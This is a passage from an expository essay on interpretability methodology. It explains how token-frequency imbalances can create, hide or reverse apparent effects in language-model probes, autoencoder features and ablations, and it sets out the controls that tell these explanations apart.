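They measured accuracy and didn't look for circuits, but an analyst could adapt the design to the plural head. The influence score would measure each sentence's effect on the head's preference for plurals, and the random sentences would need the same numbers of singular and plural nouns as the influential ones. If the preference weakened only when the influential sentences were removed, the noun counts couldn't fully explain it.

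### Replacing and shuffling words

A more destructive approach changes every sentence but keeps the word counts. Parra used it to study why models trained on English match human brain activity better than models trained on code. Parra measured the match by correlating brain scans of people reading sentences with predictions made from a model's activations on the same sentences. The models were small GPT-2s trained on altered versions of TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, with 500 million tokens and three seeds per version.

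| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original stories | 0.107 |
| Every content word replaced by its own pseudoword | 0.115 |
| Word order shuffled within sentences | about 0.103 |
| Content words redrawn at random within each part of speech | about 0.100 |
| Shuffled and redrawn | 0.096 |

None of the single changes lowered the score by a statistically detectable amount.

The pseudoword version tests whether the score depends on familiar word forms, and apparently it doesn't. This version can't show whether frequency matters, because each pseudoword has the same frequency and contexts as the word it replaces. The learning problem is therefore almost the same, with different spellings.

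Shuffling and redrawing test whether word frequencies could be enough, and the high scores suggest that they could. But the brain score leaves little room for differences between models. In Parra's main experiment, which used slightly different scoring, an untrained network averaged 0.064 and models trained on the original stories averaged 0.122, so training added only about 0.06. With three seeds, a loss of a tenth of that gain would be hard to detect. A copying or agreement circuit could also disappear from the shuffled models without visibly changing the brain score.

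The results from the code models are some evidence against a simple frequency explanation. The average token in the test sentences occurs 6.3 million times in the assembly corpus and 4.1 million times in TinyStories, yet models trained on assembly scored 0.071, close to the untrained network. More occurrences of the test tokens evidently weren't enough to raise the score, although the assembly models were trained on only about a third of their corpus.

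### Leaving nothing but the frequencies

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, went furthest and trained models on text with no order at all. They studied neurons, each of which has a "reader", the direction in the activations that makes it respond, and a "writer", the direction it adds to them. Both directions are in the same space, so the researchers could calculate

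m = u · v

where *u* is the neuron's average reader and *v* its writer. If *m* is negative, the neuron pushes back against the direction that activated it. In models trained on web pages, stories, news or books, nearly all of the 16 neurons with the largest values of *m* in each layer, ignoring sign, were negative. The researchers call such a group an opposed core.

They then shuffled all the tokens of the web text, which kept every count the same, and generated a second stream of tokens drawn independently from a Zipf distribution. No opposed core formed on either stream, and *m* stayed near zero. Token frequencies alone therefore don't produce this pattern.

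The researchers got more detail by cutting the text into chunks and shuffling the chunks without changing the order inside them.

| Tokens kept in order | Strength of the core, relative to natural text |
|---|---|
| 2 | A tenth |
| 4 | More than half |
| 8 | Four fifths |
| 16 | Nine tenths |
| 32 or more | About the same |

The core depends mostly on relations between nearby tokens. In this test, none of the core neurons had positive values on natural or fully shuffled text, but more than a fifth did when the text was shuffled so that only pairs of tokens stayed in order. An analyst who tried only this partial shuffle could mistake a side effect of the shuffling for a mechanism.

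Oh and colleagues also tested whether readers and writers belong together by pairing them at random 999 times and comparing how symmetrical the layer's response was. The trained pairing scored higher than every random one, even in models trained on shuffled text. They found the same effect in a small network trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits, which involves no token frequencies, so it seems to be a general result of training layers of this kind.

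The opposed core could still depend on token frequencies. A model trained on shuffled text can learn only those frequencies, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which property of ordered text the core needs. They never trained a model on ordered text with more even frequencies, so the core may require both word order and uneven frequencies.

Their work also shows why equal loss doesn't guarantee equal mechanisms. In a separate experiment, they reassigned the writers to different readers partway through training, then continued training. They tried this at four points in training. For three of them, the final loss came within 0.004 nats of an undisturbed run, although the writers had only partly returned to their original directions.

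### When the mechanism needs the imbalance

Balancing the corpus can remove a condition the model needs to learn a useful, general mechanism. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that models learned to use examples in their input, without any change to their weights, when the training data had many rare classes and items appeared in bursts. Models trained on data with a Zipf-like skew could both memorize classes and learn from context.

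A plausible reason is that memorizing works well for common classes, while for rare ones the model does better to use the examples in its context. If a balanced corpus makes every class common enough to memorize, learning to use those examples helps the model less. An analyst might then find no copying circuit in the balanced model and dismiss the original circuit as a by-product of word frequencies. The circuit would be frequency-driven by the definition used for the plural head, but that definition describes its origin, and the circuit might still copy both common and rare tokens.

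Rebalancing the corpus could also change the model's general quality. As Chung and Kim enlarged the vocabulary and token frequencies became more uneven, the average loss per word fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.183 to 13.399. Chung and Kim attribute the improvement to the greater imbalance, but this is hard to establish by varying vocabulary size alone, because a larger vocabulary also shortens the token sequences and enlarges the embedding matrix. If they are right, a more balanced corpus would make a model worse on common words, and a mechanism missing after retraining might be part of a general decline. Testing a few unrelated abilities would help detect such a decline.

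For some mechanisms, reversing the imbalance is more informative than removing it. In the constructed corpus, changing 100 million of the 150 million singulars to plurals leaves 50 million singulars and 150 million plurals. If the original model marked plurals because they were the rarer class, the new model should mark singulars and treat "plural" as the default. The imbalance is as large as before, so the result can't be explained by a lack of imbalance. If the new model still marks plurals, the visible "-s" ending becomes a more likely explanation.

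### Cost and model size

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their influence scores, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly 21 per model. Testing the plural head with five seeds on each of three corpora (original, balanced, and rewritten without balancing) would take 15 runs and about 320 GPU-hours at that model size. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need about 10,000 times as much compute, or more than 3 million GPU-hours for the same 15 runs.

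Most researchers will have to use small models, and the evidence on whether small models represent larger ones is mixed. Chung and Kim found the same trade-off between common and rare words in models with 85 million and 450 million parameters. Oh and colleagues found opposed cores in models from 29 million parameters up to the released OLMo-1B, but they ran their shuffling experiments only on models with about 35 million parameters or fewer. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training data affected small and large models in correlated ways, and another in which the most influential text for larger models shared fewer words with the test.

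Model size matters most when a mechanism depends on a frequency threshold, like the one Merullo and colleagues found for linear maps of facts (about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in OLMo-1B). If rebalancing raised a set of rare facts to 2,000 co-occurrences, the larger model might develop a linear map while the smaller one did not change. Repeating the experiment at two or three small model sizes would at least show whether the effect of rebalancing depends on size.

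## What it means when an effect vanishes, shrinks, holds or strengthens

Rebalancing gives an analyst two measurements of the same effect, one from the original data and one from the balanced data. If only the probe set changed, both measurements use the same model weights, and one formula can account for an effect that vanishes, shrinks, holds or strengthens. If the analyst retrained the model, the weights changed too, and the comparison is harder to interpret.

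### One formula for four outcomes

Suppose the plural head's response to a noun is

response = a + β × plural + γ × log₁₀ f

Here *plural* is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, *f* is the noun's frequency in the training corpus, and *a* is a constant. The effect of plurality among equally common nouns is β, and γ is the change in response for every tenfold rise in frequency. The naive contrast, which is the average response to plurals minus the average response to singulars, is then

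naive contrast = β + γΔf

where Δf is the average log frequency of the plurals minus that of the singulars. The plurals on the original list are ten times rarer, so Δf = −1. Balancing the list sets Δf to zero, which leaves β.

| Effect of plurality, β | Response to frequency, γ | Original list | Balanced list | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Vanishes |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Shrinks |
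| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Holds |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Strengthens |

In the last row, the head responds more strongly to common nouns. The plurals are rarer, so frequency lowers their average response by 0.2 and hides part of the effect of plurality, a pattern statisticians call suppression.

Suppression can also hide an effect completely or reverse its sign. If β and γ are both 0.2, the original contrast is zero. If β is 0.1 and γ is 0.2, the original contrast is −0.1, and the effect seems to favor singulars. An analyst who balances the list only for heads that show an effect will never test the head whose contrast is zero.

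### Effects that vanish, shrink or hold

An effect that vanishes on a balanced list was probably a probe-set artefact, provided the list is large enough to detect a real effect. The analyst can check in advance whether frequency could explain the whole contrast. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, describe a condition that Cornfield and colleagues derived for epidemiology. Applied to the plural head, it means that if rarity is the only cause,

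difference in firing = effect of rarity on firing × difference in rarity

Suppose the head fires on 60% of the plurals and 30% of the singulars, and that 80% of the plurals and 30% of the singulars are rare. Rarity alone would explain the 30-point difference in firing only if the head fired on rare nouns 60 percentage points more often than on common ones. If the gap between rare and common nouns of the same grammatical number is actually 20 points, rarity accounts for only 10 of the 30.

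An association can vanish in this way when researchers adjust for frequency with a regression instead of balancing. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) compares the age at which children learn Spanish nouns with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each noun is to a language model. Among 154 nouns with at least five examples of child-directed speech, surprisal measures from three models had correlations of 0.14 to 0.17 with age. None explained significant variance beyond log frequency and word length. The closest had a p-value of 0.055, but its coefficient had the opposite sign to its original correlation. A sample of 154 nouns is too small to rule out a weak independent effect of surprisal.

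When an effect shrinks, the remainder may still come from frequency because the balancing may be incomplete. Suppose β is zero and γ is −0.7, so the original contrast of 0.7 comes entirely from frequency. If wide bands leave a gap of −0.3, a contrast of 0.21 remains. The analyst can detect this by measuring the contrast at several gaps. If the points lie on a line that reaches zero when the gap does, plurality accounts for none of the contrast.

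An effect that holds suggests that γ is near zero. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) bases its main claim about sparse-autoencoder features that favor one part of speech on a correlation of 0.416. Features that respond only to a very common word such as "the" could have inflated this figure, since such a word nearly always has the same part of speech. The researchers divided the features into five groups by the average log frequency of the tokens that activate them most, and the correlation within groups ranged from 0.37 to 0.51. It was highest in the second most frequent group, but if words like "the" had caused the correlation, it should have been highest in the most frequent one.

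Sometimes the effect being tested is itself about frequency. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the predictions read from a model's early layers. The researchers read these predictions with TunedLens, a probe trained to convert a layer's activations into next-token predictions. Common tokens also dominate the probe's training, so the researchers retrained it with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token. That token still appeared overwhelmingly often among the early layers' top predictions. This is good evidence that the probe's training didn't cause the pattern, but the language model's training on text with uneven token frequencies still could have.

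A result can also hold because two changes cancel out, or because the balancing hardly changed the frequency gap. The analyst should therefore report the effect alongside Δf before and after balancing.

### Suppression in regression

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that researchers measure all three of these in the same way. They add a third variable to the analysis and see how much the relationship between the first two changes. In a regression, the adjusted coefficient for plurality is

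(r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the response's correlation with plurality, r₂ is its correlation with rarity, and r₁₂ is the correlation between plurality and rarity. This assumes that the analyst has rescaled all three variables to have a standard deviation of 1.

Nickerson and Brown work through four cases with abstract variables, and their numbers can also be applied to the plural head. In each case r₁ is 0.44 and r₁₂ is 0.60.

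| Correlation of response with rarity | Adjusted effect of plurality | Adjusted effect of rarity | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Redundancy |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | Negative suppression |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 | Classical suppression |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | Reciprocal suppression |

Redundancy is the most common case, and in it both variables lose some of their apparent effect. The second row is the easiest to misjudge. The plural effect grows from 0.44 to 0.59 after adjustment because, among nouns of the same number, the response falls with rarity. An analyst might expect the effect to shrink, since the head responds slightly more to rare nouns across the whole list. With these values of r₁ and r₁₂, the effect of plurality grows whenever the correlation between response and rarity is below 0.44 × 0.60, or about 0.26. A plot of response against frequency for all the nouns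 together can therefore suggest the wrong direction, so the analyst should plot singulars and plurals separately.

No published interpretability result seems to show an effect getting stronger when token frequency is balanced, so the plural head is a constructed example. White and Arase did find a larger frequency effect on grammar scores when they matched sentences for token count, but that is a different adjustment, and the choice of sentences could explain the increase.

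### Simpson's paradox

An association can reverse direction when researchers combine groups, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* (Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe, 2008) illustrates it with simulated data on 1,000 men.

| Share with high blood pressure | Low birth weight | High birth weight |
|---|---|---|
| Now 90 kg or less | 23.1% | 19.9% |
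| Now over 90 kg | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| All men | 27.2% | 36.2% |

Men with a low birth weight are more likely to have high blood pressure within both groups of current weight, but less likely to have it in the combined data. The reversal happens because heavy men have high blood pressure much more often, and only 12% of men with a low birth weight now weigh over 90 kg, compared with 46% of men with a high birth weight.

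The plural head with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 follows the same pattern. Among equally common nouns, it responds more to plurals, but across the original list it responds more to singulars, because most of the common nouns are singular. Nickerson and Brown call this reversal the strong form of the paradox and distinguish it from a weak form, in which the combined data show no association. They show that for tables of three yes-or-no variables, the strong form is equivalent to negative suppression and the weak form to classical suppression.

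A related reversal has appeared in interpretability research. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, examined a common test for which layers matter for a task. They perturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measured the loss of accuracy on two corpora, solutions to math problems (GSM8K) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext). The interaction they calculated is

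(early damage on math − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on math − late damage on Wikipedia)

A positive value would normally suggest that early layers specialize in math. When the models predicted the token three positions ahead, the value was positive in all three models the researchers analyzed in detail. It became negative in all three when the researchers excluded positions where the correct token was whitespace.

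| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

Whitespace made up 8.1% to 9.5% of the correct tokens in the math solutions and less than 3% in the Wikipedia text. When the researchers perturbed the late layers, the models predicted a single space at 70% to 91% of the positions in the math solutions, whatever the correct token was, so their accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This made the perturbation seem less harmful to math than it was, and the early layers look more important by comparison.

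Like Simpson's paradox, this comes from averaging over groups that are unequally common in the two corpora. It isn't the strong form of the paradox, because one group, whitespace, agrees with the combined result. Among the corpus pairs that Li and colleagues had rated high or medium risk, the sign reversed in all 14 cases where the combined result was positive.

Reweighting and exclusion can give different results, because one group with a large effect can determine the sign of a balanced average. When Li and colleagues gave both corpora Wikipedia's mixture of token types, the interaction was negative for Qwen and Llama but still +0.007 for Gemma. Whitespace made up only 2.7% of the mixture but contributed +0.019, while all the other types together contributed −0.012.

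Some of their results got stronger without whitespace. The interaction between children's stories and news rose from +0.010 to +0.021 in Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed at +0.006 in Llama and fell from +0.006 to +0.005 in Gemma. Removing whitespace changes the mix of token types but doesn't equalize their frequencies, so the increase in Qwen isn't an example of an effect strengthening after frequency balancing.

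### Which result answers the question

A researcher can't tell from the arithmetic of these reversals which result to believe. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, argues that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates is a causal problem that statistical criteria can't solve. Gilthorpe and Tu, in *Response to* (2020), commend Nickerson and Brown's algebra but stress that deciding whether an adjustment is valid requires causal reasoning.

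In the blood-pressure example, a man's birth weight may affect his adult weight, which may then affect his blood pressure. Adult weight is then a mediator, a step between cause and effect, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If instead some unobserved factor affects both weights, and birth weight doesn't affect adult weight, adjusting may be appropriate. Tu and colleagues note that both explanations can fit the same correlations. MacKinnon and colleagues say more generally that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and differ only in meaning.

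Frequency could be partly a mediator for the plural head, since people may mention one key more often than several, which would make "keys" rarer because it is plural. If an analyst wants to know how the head responds to singulars and plurals in ordinary text, frequency is part of the answer, and the right contrast is the one in a representative sample. The balanced contrast is the right one for testing a claim that the head detects plurality itself. If the frequency gap exists only because of how somebody compiled the noun list, the original contrast applies to little beyond that list.

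### Other reasons an effect can grow

An increase after rebalancing doesn't have to be suppression. The formula assumes that β is the same at every frequency, and it may not be. Suppose the head's preference for plurals is 0.2 among frequent nouns and 0.8 among rare ones. If 90% of the nouns in each class are frequent, the average preference is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

With equal numbers of frequent and rare nouns, the average effect is 0.50. Frequency wasn't a confound in either list, since both classes had the same mixture of frequent and rare nouns. Rebalancing changed only the weights in the average, so the analyst should report the effects for the two frequency groups, 0.2 and 0.8, separately.

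Some measures grow because the classes have become more equal in size. If plurals make up a share *p* of the probe set, the variance between the two classes is proportional to p(1 − p), as in the earlier covariance calculation. Increasing their share from 10% to 50% raises this factor from 0.09 to 0.25, so a plural component can move up the ranking without any change in how the model represents plurals. Correlations also grow. If the class averages differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each class is 1, the same increase in share raises the correlation between response and plurality from 0.29 to 0.45, even though the difference between the averages stays the same.

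A classifier's advantage over guessing can also depend on class sizes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will carry an error forward, bypass it or correct it. Bypasses made up 67% of the default sample and 45% of a more balanced one, so always guessing "bypass" would give 67% and 45% accuracy. A hypothetical probe with 75% accuracy on both samples would beat this guess by 8 points on the first and 30 on the second.

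A direction's share of the total variance can grow even when its own variance stays the same. In the earlier example of a token direction and a formality direction, the formality direction had a variance of 2 throughout. Suppose the remaining directions have a combined variance of 8. When the token makes up 20% of the probe set, the total is 5 + 2 + 8 = 15, and formality accounts for 13.3% of it. When the token makes up 2%, the total is 1.49 + 2 + 8 = 11.49, and formality accounts for 17.4%.

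Accuracy-based scores can also change because an ablation can't ruin a prediction that was already wrong. An ablation that spoils half of a model's correct answers lowers accuracy by 30 points if it started at 60% and by 45 points if it started at 90%. Balancing by dropping rare words may raise the starting accuracy and make the component look more important. Li and colleagues found an effect of this kind in content words one token ahead. Their interaction ranged from +0.0086 to +0.0148 in five models, all of which initially predicted more of the math tokens correctly. When they gave both corpora the same proportion of tokens that the intact model got right, the estimates fell to between −0.0028 and +0.0031, and none differed reliably from zero.

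An increase after balancing is more likely to be noise when the balanced set is smaller. Suppose the analyst starts with 200 nouns per class and keeps 50 of them, and responses have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Contrasts from random subsamples of that size would vary around the full-list contrast with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Roughly one in eight would show an increase of at least 0.2, the size of the increase in the suppression example.

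The risk is greater if the analyst tries several balanced lists and reports the one with the strongest effect. With ten independent comparisons and no real change, the largest increase would average about 0.27. In another test of surprisal in the Spanish study, one of six correlations adjusted for frequency and length looked significant on its own (p = 0.032), but not after correction for six tests (p = 0.19).

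Rebalancing can also introduce a new confound. If token count affects the response too, the contrast becomes

β + γΔf + δΔn

where Δn is the difference in average token count and δ is the effect of one extra token. Suppose β is 0.3, γ is zero and δ is 0.4. On the original list singulars and plurals have equal token counts, so the contrast is 0.3. The analyst then replaces the common singulars with rare singulars that happen to be single tokens, while half the plurals on the new list have two. The contrast rises to 0.5, although frequency never had any effect. When Makou and colleagues tested how Pythia models copy words of different frequencies, they reduced this risk by using only lowercase single-token words and matching their lengths across frequency bands.

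### Checks that distinguish the explanations

| Reason for the increase | Check | Result that supports this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression by frequency | Graded balancing | The contrast changes in step with the frequency gap |
| Different effects by band | Effects by band | Each band gives the same effect as before |
| More equal class sizes | Unstandardized effects | The distance between class averages hasn't changed |
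| Smaller total variance | Unstandardized effects | The component's own variance hasn't changed |
| Higher starting accuracy | Ablation, scored separately for tokens the intact model got right and wrong | The increase disappears when both sets have the same proportions |
| Noise | Random subsamples | Many of them show an equally large increase |
| Selection | Held-out data | The increase disappears on nouns that played no part in the choice |
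| New confound | Graded balancing with different nouns | The result depends on which nouns the analyst adds |

Graded balancing means measuring the contrast at several frequency gaps instead of only before and after balancing. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the contrast should be 0.3 at a gap of −1, 0.4 at −0.5 and 0.5 at zero. If the analyst continues past balance until the plurals are ten times more common than the singulars, the contrast should reach 0.7. Random noise is unlikely to produce such a regular series.

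A new confound could also make the effect strengthen as the frequency gap closes, if the analyst closes the gap by gradually adding the same unusual nouns. The analyst can check for this by reaching each gap in two ways, for example by dropping common singulars from the old list and by adding rare singulars from a new source. If suppression is the cause, both ways should give the same contrast, provided the effect of plurality doesn't itself vary with frequency.

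Measuring the effect within each frequency band can help distinguish suppression from an effect that varies with frequency. In the suppression example, the contrast is about 0.5 within every narrow band, well above the original 0.3. When the effect varies and both classes have the same mix of frequencies, the original figure of 0.26 lies between the band effects of 0.2 and 0.8. Real data may combine suppression with a varying effect, in which case a single β can't describe the result.

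Random subsamples show how much an estimate varies by chance. If a probe improves after balancing, the analyst should also test it on the dropped items, in case balancing removed the hardest ones.

Held-out data is useful only if the analyst chooses the head, the balancing method and the measure before looking at the results. Li and colleagues fixed their corpus pairs and the rule for rating them before running any perturbations. But they set the thresholds for judging the outcomes after seeing some calibration results, so they describe the held-out evaluation as exploratory.

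Ablation can test whether a component that looks stronger after rebalancing also matters more to the model. Rebalancing a probe set doesn't change the model's weights, so ablating the same component in the same sentence has the same effect as before if the replacement activation is the same. With mean ablation, the analyst should keep the old mean for this comparison, because a new mean from the rebalanced set would change the intervention.

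Recomputing the component on the balanced list may change its direction. A difference of means on the original list combines plurality with rarity, and balancing should leave mostly plurality. If it does, ablating the new direction should affect the choice between "is" and "are" more than ablating the old one, and should have less effect on words that differ only in frequency. If the new direction explains more variance but ablating it doesn't affect agreement more, the larger variance is weak evidence of a stronger plural mechanism.

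### When the effect grows after retraining

Retraining can change β and γ as well as the frequency gap, so we can no longer use the formula to attribute the whole change to that gap. Suppose the head's preference for plurals is 0.3 in the original model and 0.5 in a model trained on a balanced corpus, each measured on its own frequency-matched noun list. Frequency can't have suppressed the first result, because that list was already balanced. The new model may have learned to process plurals better.

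In the earlier constructed corpus, rebalancing doubled the number of plural nouns from 50 million to 100 million, so the vectors for those tokens receive more updates during training. This matters most for very rare tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes "glitch tokens" in GPT-2, which are so rare that their embeddings are barely trained. Many of the 141 known examples never occur in a 9-billion-token sample of OpenWebText. If the embedding of a rare plural contains little information about number, the head can't respond to it properly. More training could improve that embedding and strengthen the response without changing the head.

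Two further training runs would help separate the number of examples from the balance between classes.

| Training run | Singular nouns | Plural nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 150 million | 50 million |
| Balanced corpus | 100 million | 100 million |
| Original corpus, twice the training | 300 million | 100 million |
| Balanced corpus, half the training | 50 million | 50 million |

If the third run produces as strong a head as the second, more training on plurals is enough to explain the increase. If the fourth also produces a stronger head than the original run, the balance itself probably matters, since that model was trained on no more plurals than the original. The last two runs also change the amount of training on everything else, so the analyst should compare the models' performance on unrelated tasks.

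A check that takes fewer resources is to leave the frequencies of some nouns unchanged while rebalancing the rest of the corpus. If the head's preference also grows for those nouns, the cause can't be extra updates on those nouns. However, this check can't rule out that the head improved from training on other plurals.

### What a stronger effect establishes

If a probe-set effect strengthens after rebalancing and the checks rule out the other explanations, the analyst can conclude that the frequency imbalance didn't create the effect. Here the imbalance made the original contrast too small, but it would have inflated the contrast if it had created the plural preference.

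This doesn't make an effect that strengthened more trustworthy than one that held or shrank. In the table of four outcomes, three heads end with a preference of 0.5 for plurals, although they started at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The change shows only how frequency affected each original measurement.

A stronger effect also doesn't show that the head's mechanism is robust to token frequency. The model may have learned to mark plurals because they were rarer in its training corpus, and the head may still respond more strongly to the more common plurals. Its effect would then rise from 0.3 to 0.5 on a balanced probe set, but could disappear if the model were retrained on a balanced corpus.

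## What rebalancing misses and which other controls catch it

If the plural head keeps its preference on a balanced noun list, token frequency no longer explains the preference, but other properties of the text, the method or the experiment still could. Researchers disagree about how much of what they find in language models comes from the model itself, and these other possible sources of error need their own controls.

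### The probe learns the task itself

A probe can succeed by memorizing its training examples instead of reading something the model represents. For Pythia-70m, a linear probe has 512 weights and a constant, so it can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 513 points, unless the points line up in some special way. The original list has 400 nouns, so the probe could separate them perfectly even if the "singular" and "plural" labels had been assigned by coin toss. Balancing the frequencies doesn't prevent this, and it makes a perfect fit easier if it shortens the list.

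Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability directly. They gave every word type a random label, so that "cat" might get tag 17 wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

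Popular probes for ELMo, an earlier language model, had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly better at identifying parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. An analyst who compared only accuracy could therefore have chosen the wrong layer.

This control is informative only if the same words appear in the training and test sets. If the test nouns are all new, no probe can predict their random labels, but memorizing the training nouns doesn't help a probe on the real task either.

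A highly selective probe can still rely on token frequency, because the real labels may be related to rarity and the random ones aren't. He et al. dealt with both problems by shuffling labels only among tokens with similar properties.

### The method finds structure in any network

Sparse autoencoders don't use labels, so researchers test them by running them on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

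- random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- random weights everywhere except in the embedding and unembedding matrices
- the model's saved weights from before its first training step

They also included a control that should fail. In it, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise at every occurrence.

The researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

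In Pythia-6.9b, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained model's, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

A random network can produce interpretable features because it passes on structure from its input. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

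Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks make unstructured input look sparser. They leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

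H = −Σ q_t log q_t

Here q_t is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an *H* of 0, and a feature that responds equally to eight tokens has an *H* of 3. *H* rose in later layers of trained models, while in random networks it was usually lower and didn't rise with depth. But *H* was also high in the noise control, so a high value alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

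Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average explanation score is poor evidence that the model's training produced the features, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models. They tested only the Pythia family.

A random network passes on token identity, so some of the single-token features that Dooms and Wilhelm found in GPT-2 small's autoencoders might have appeared even if GPT-2 had never been trained. Balancing token frequencies wouldn't have revealed this, because a random network passes on the identity of rare and common tokens alike.

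The choice of random network matters too. Random networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained checkpoint did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. An analyst who used only the checkpoint might mistake a difference in scale for something the model had learned.

### The interpretation holds on one dataset

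If an analyst uses recipes to study the plural head, most of the plural nouns will be ingredients. The head could be responding to plurals or to food, and matching the nouns for frequency wouldn't show which.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described a general version of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. A neuron in BERT could seem to encode one simple concept based on the sentences that activated it most in one dataset, but a different concept based on those in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets.

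The same thing happens with sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single autoencoder feature, which another language model had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The feature detects an English phrase, so testing it on more English sentences would not have shown that the description was too broad.

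### The feature detects a token

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One autoencoder feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had measured activations at the last token of each text, which was more often a full stop in ChatGPT's texts and more often a space in the human ones. An analyst could balance the total number of full stops between the groups and still miss this difference in position. A classifier given only the last token would detect it without a language model.

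When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe on 2.8 million tokens from The Pile, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the autoencoder wasn't necessary to find the problem.

Token detectors can make a sophisticated method look more successful than it is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, in which a person inspects the autoencoder features that most affect a classifier and ablates those that seem irrelevant to its task. They tested it on short biographies of nurses and professors. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data but not in the test data, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly on the test data.

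*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler alternative, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and then train an ordinary probe. The results below are for Pythia-70m. "Worst group" means the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Treatment | Layer | Accuracy | Worst group |
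|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 63% | |
| Ablate 45 features from after the embedding layer | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablate 10 features of the embeddings | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate all 55 features | 4 | 88.5% | 76% |
| Ablate all 55 features, then fine-tune | 4 | 93% | |
| Delete gendered tokens | 4 | 86.5% | |
| Delete gendered tokens | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Most of SHIFT's benefit came from ten embedding features, which contain no information about context. Deleting tokens is an extreme form of rebalancing, since it reduces the frequency of "she" and "he" to zero in both professions. Deletion did slightly worse than SHIFT at layer 4, but at layer 1 it did at least as well as SHIFT with fine-tuning. With a different model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the deletion.

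The post treats this as evidence that the dataset is too easy, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting tokens also requires knowing in advance which words cause the problem, whereas inspecting features might reveal a problem nobody suspected. But success on this task isn't evidence that a method can remove a concept with no telltale words.

### The ablation does general damage

Ablating the plural head might make a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" only because it makes the model worse at everything. A frequency-matched noun list can't rule this out, so the analyst also needs to ablate other heads and measure how ablating the plural head affects other tasks.

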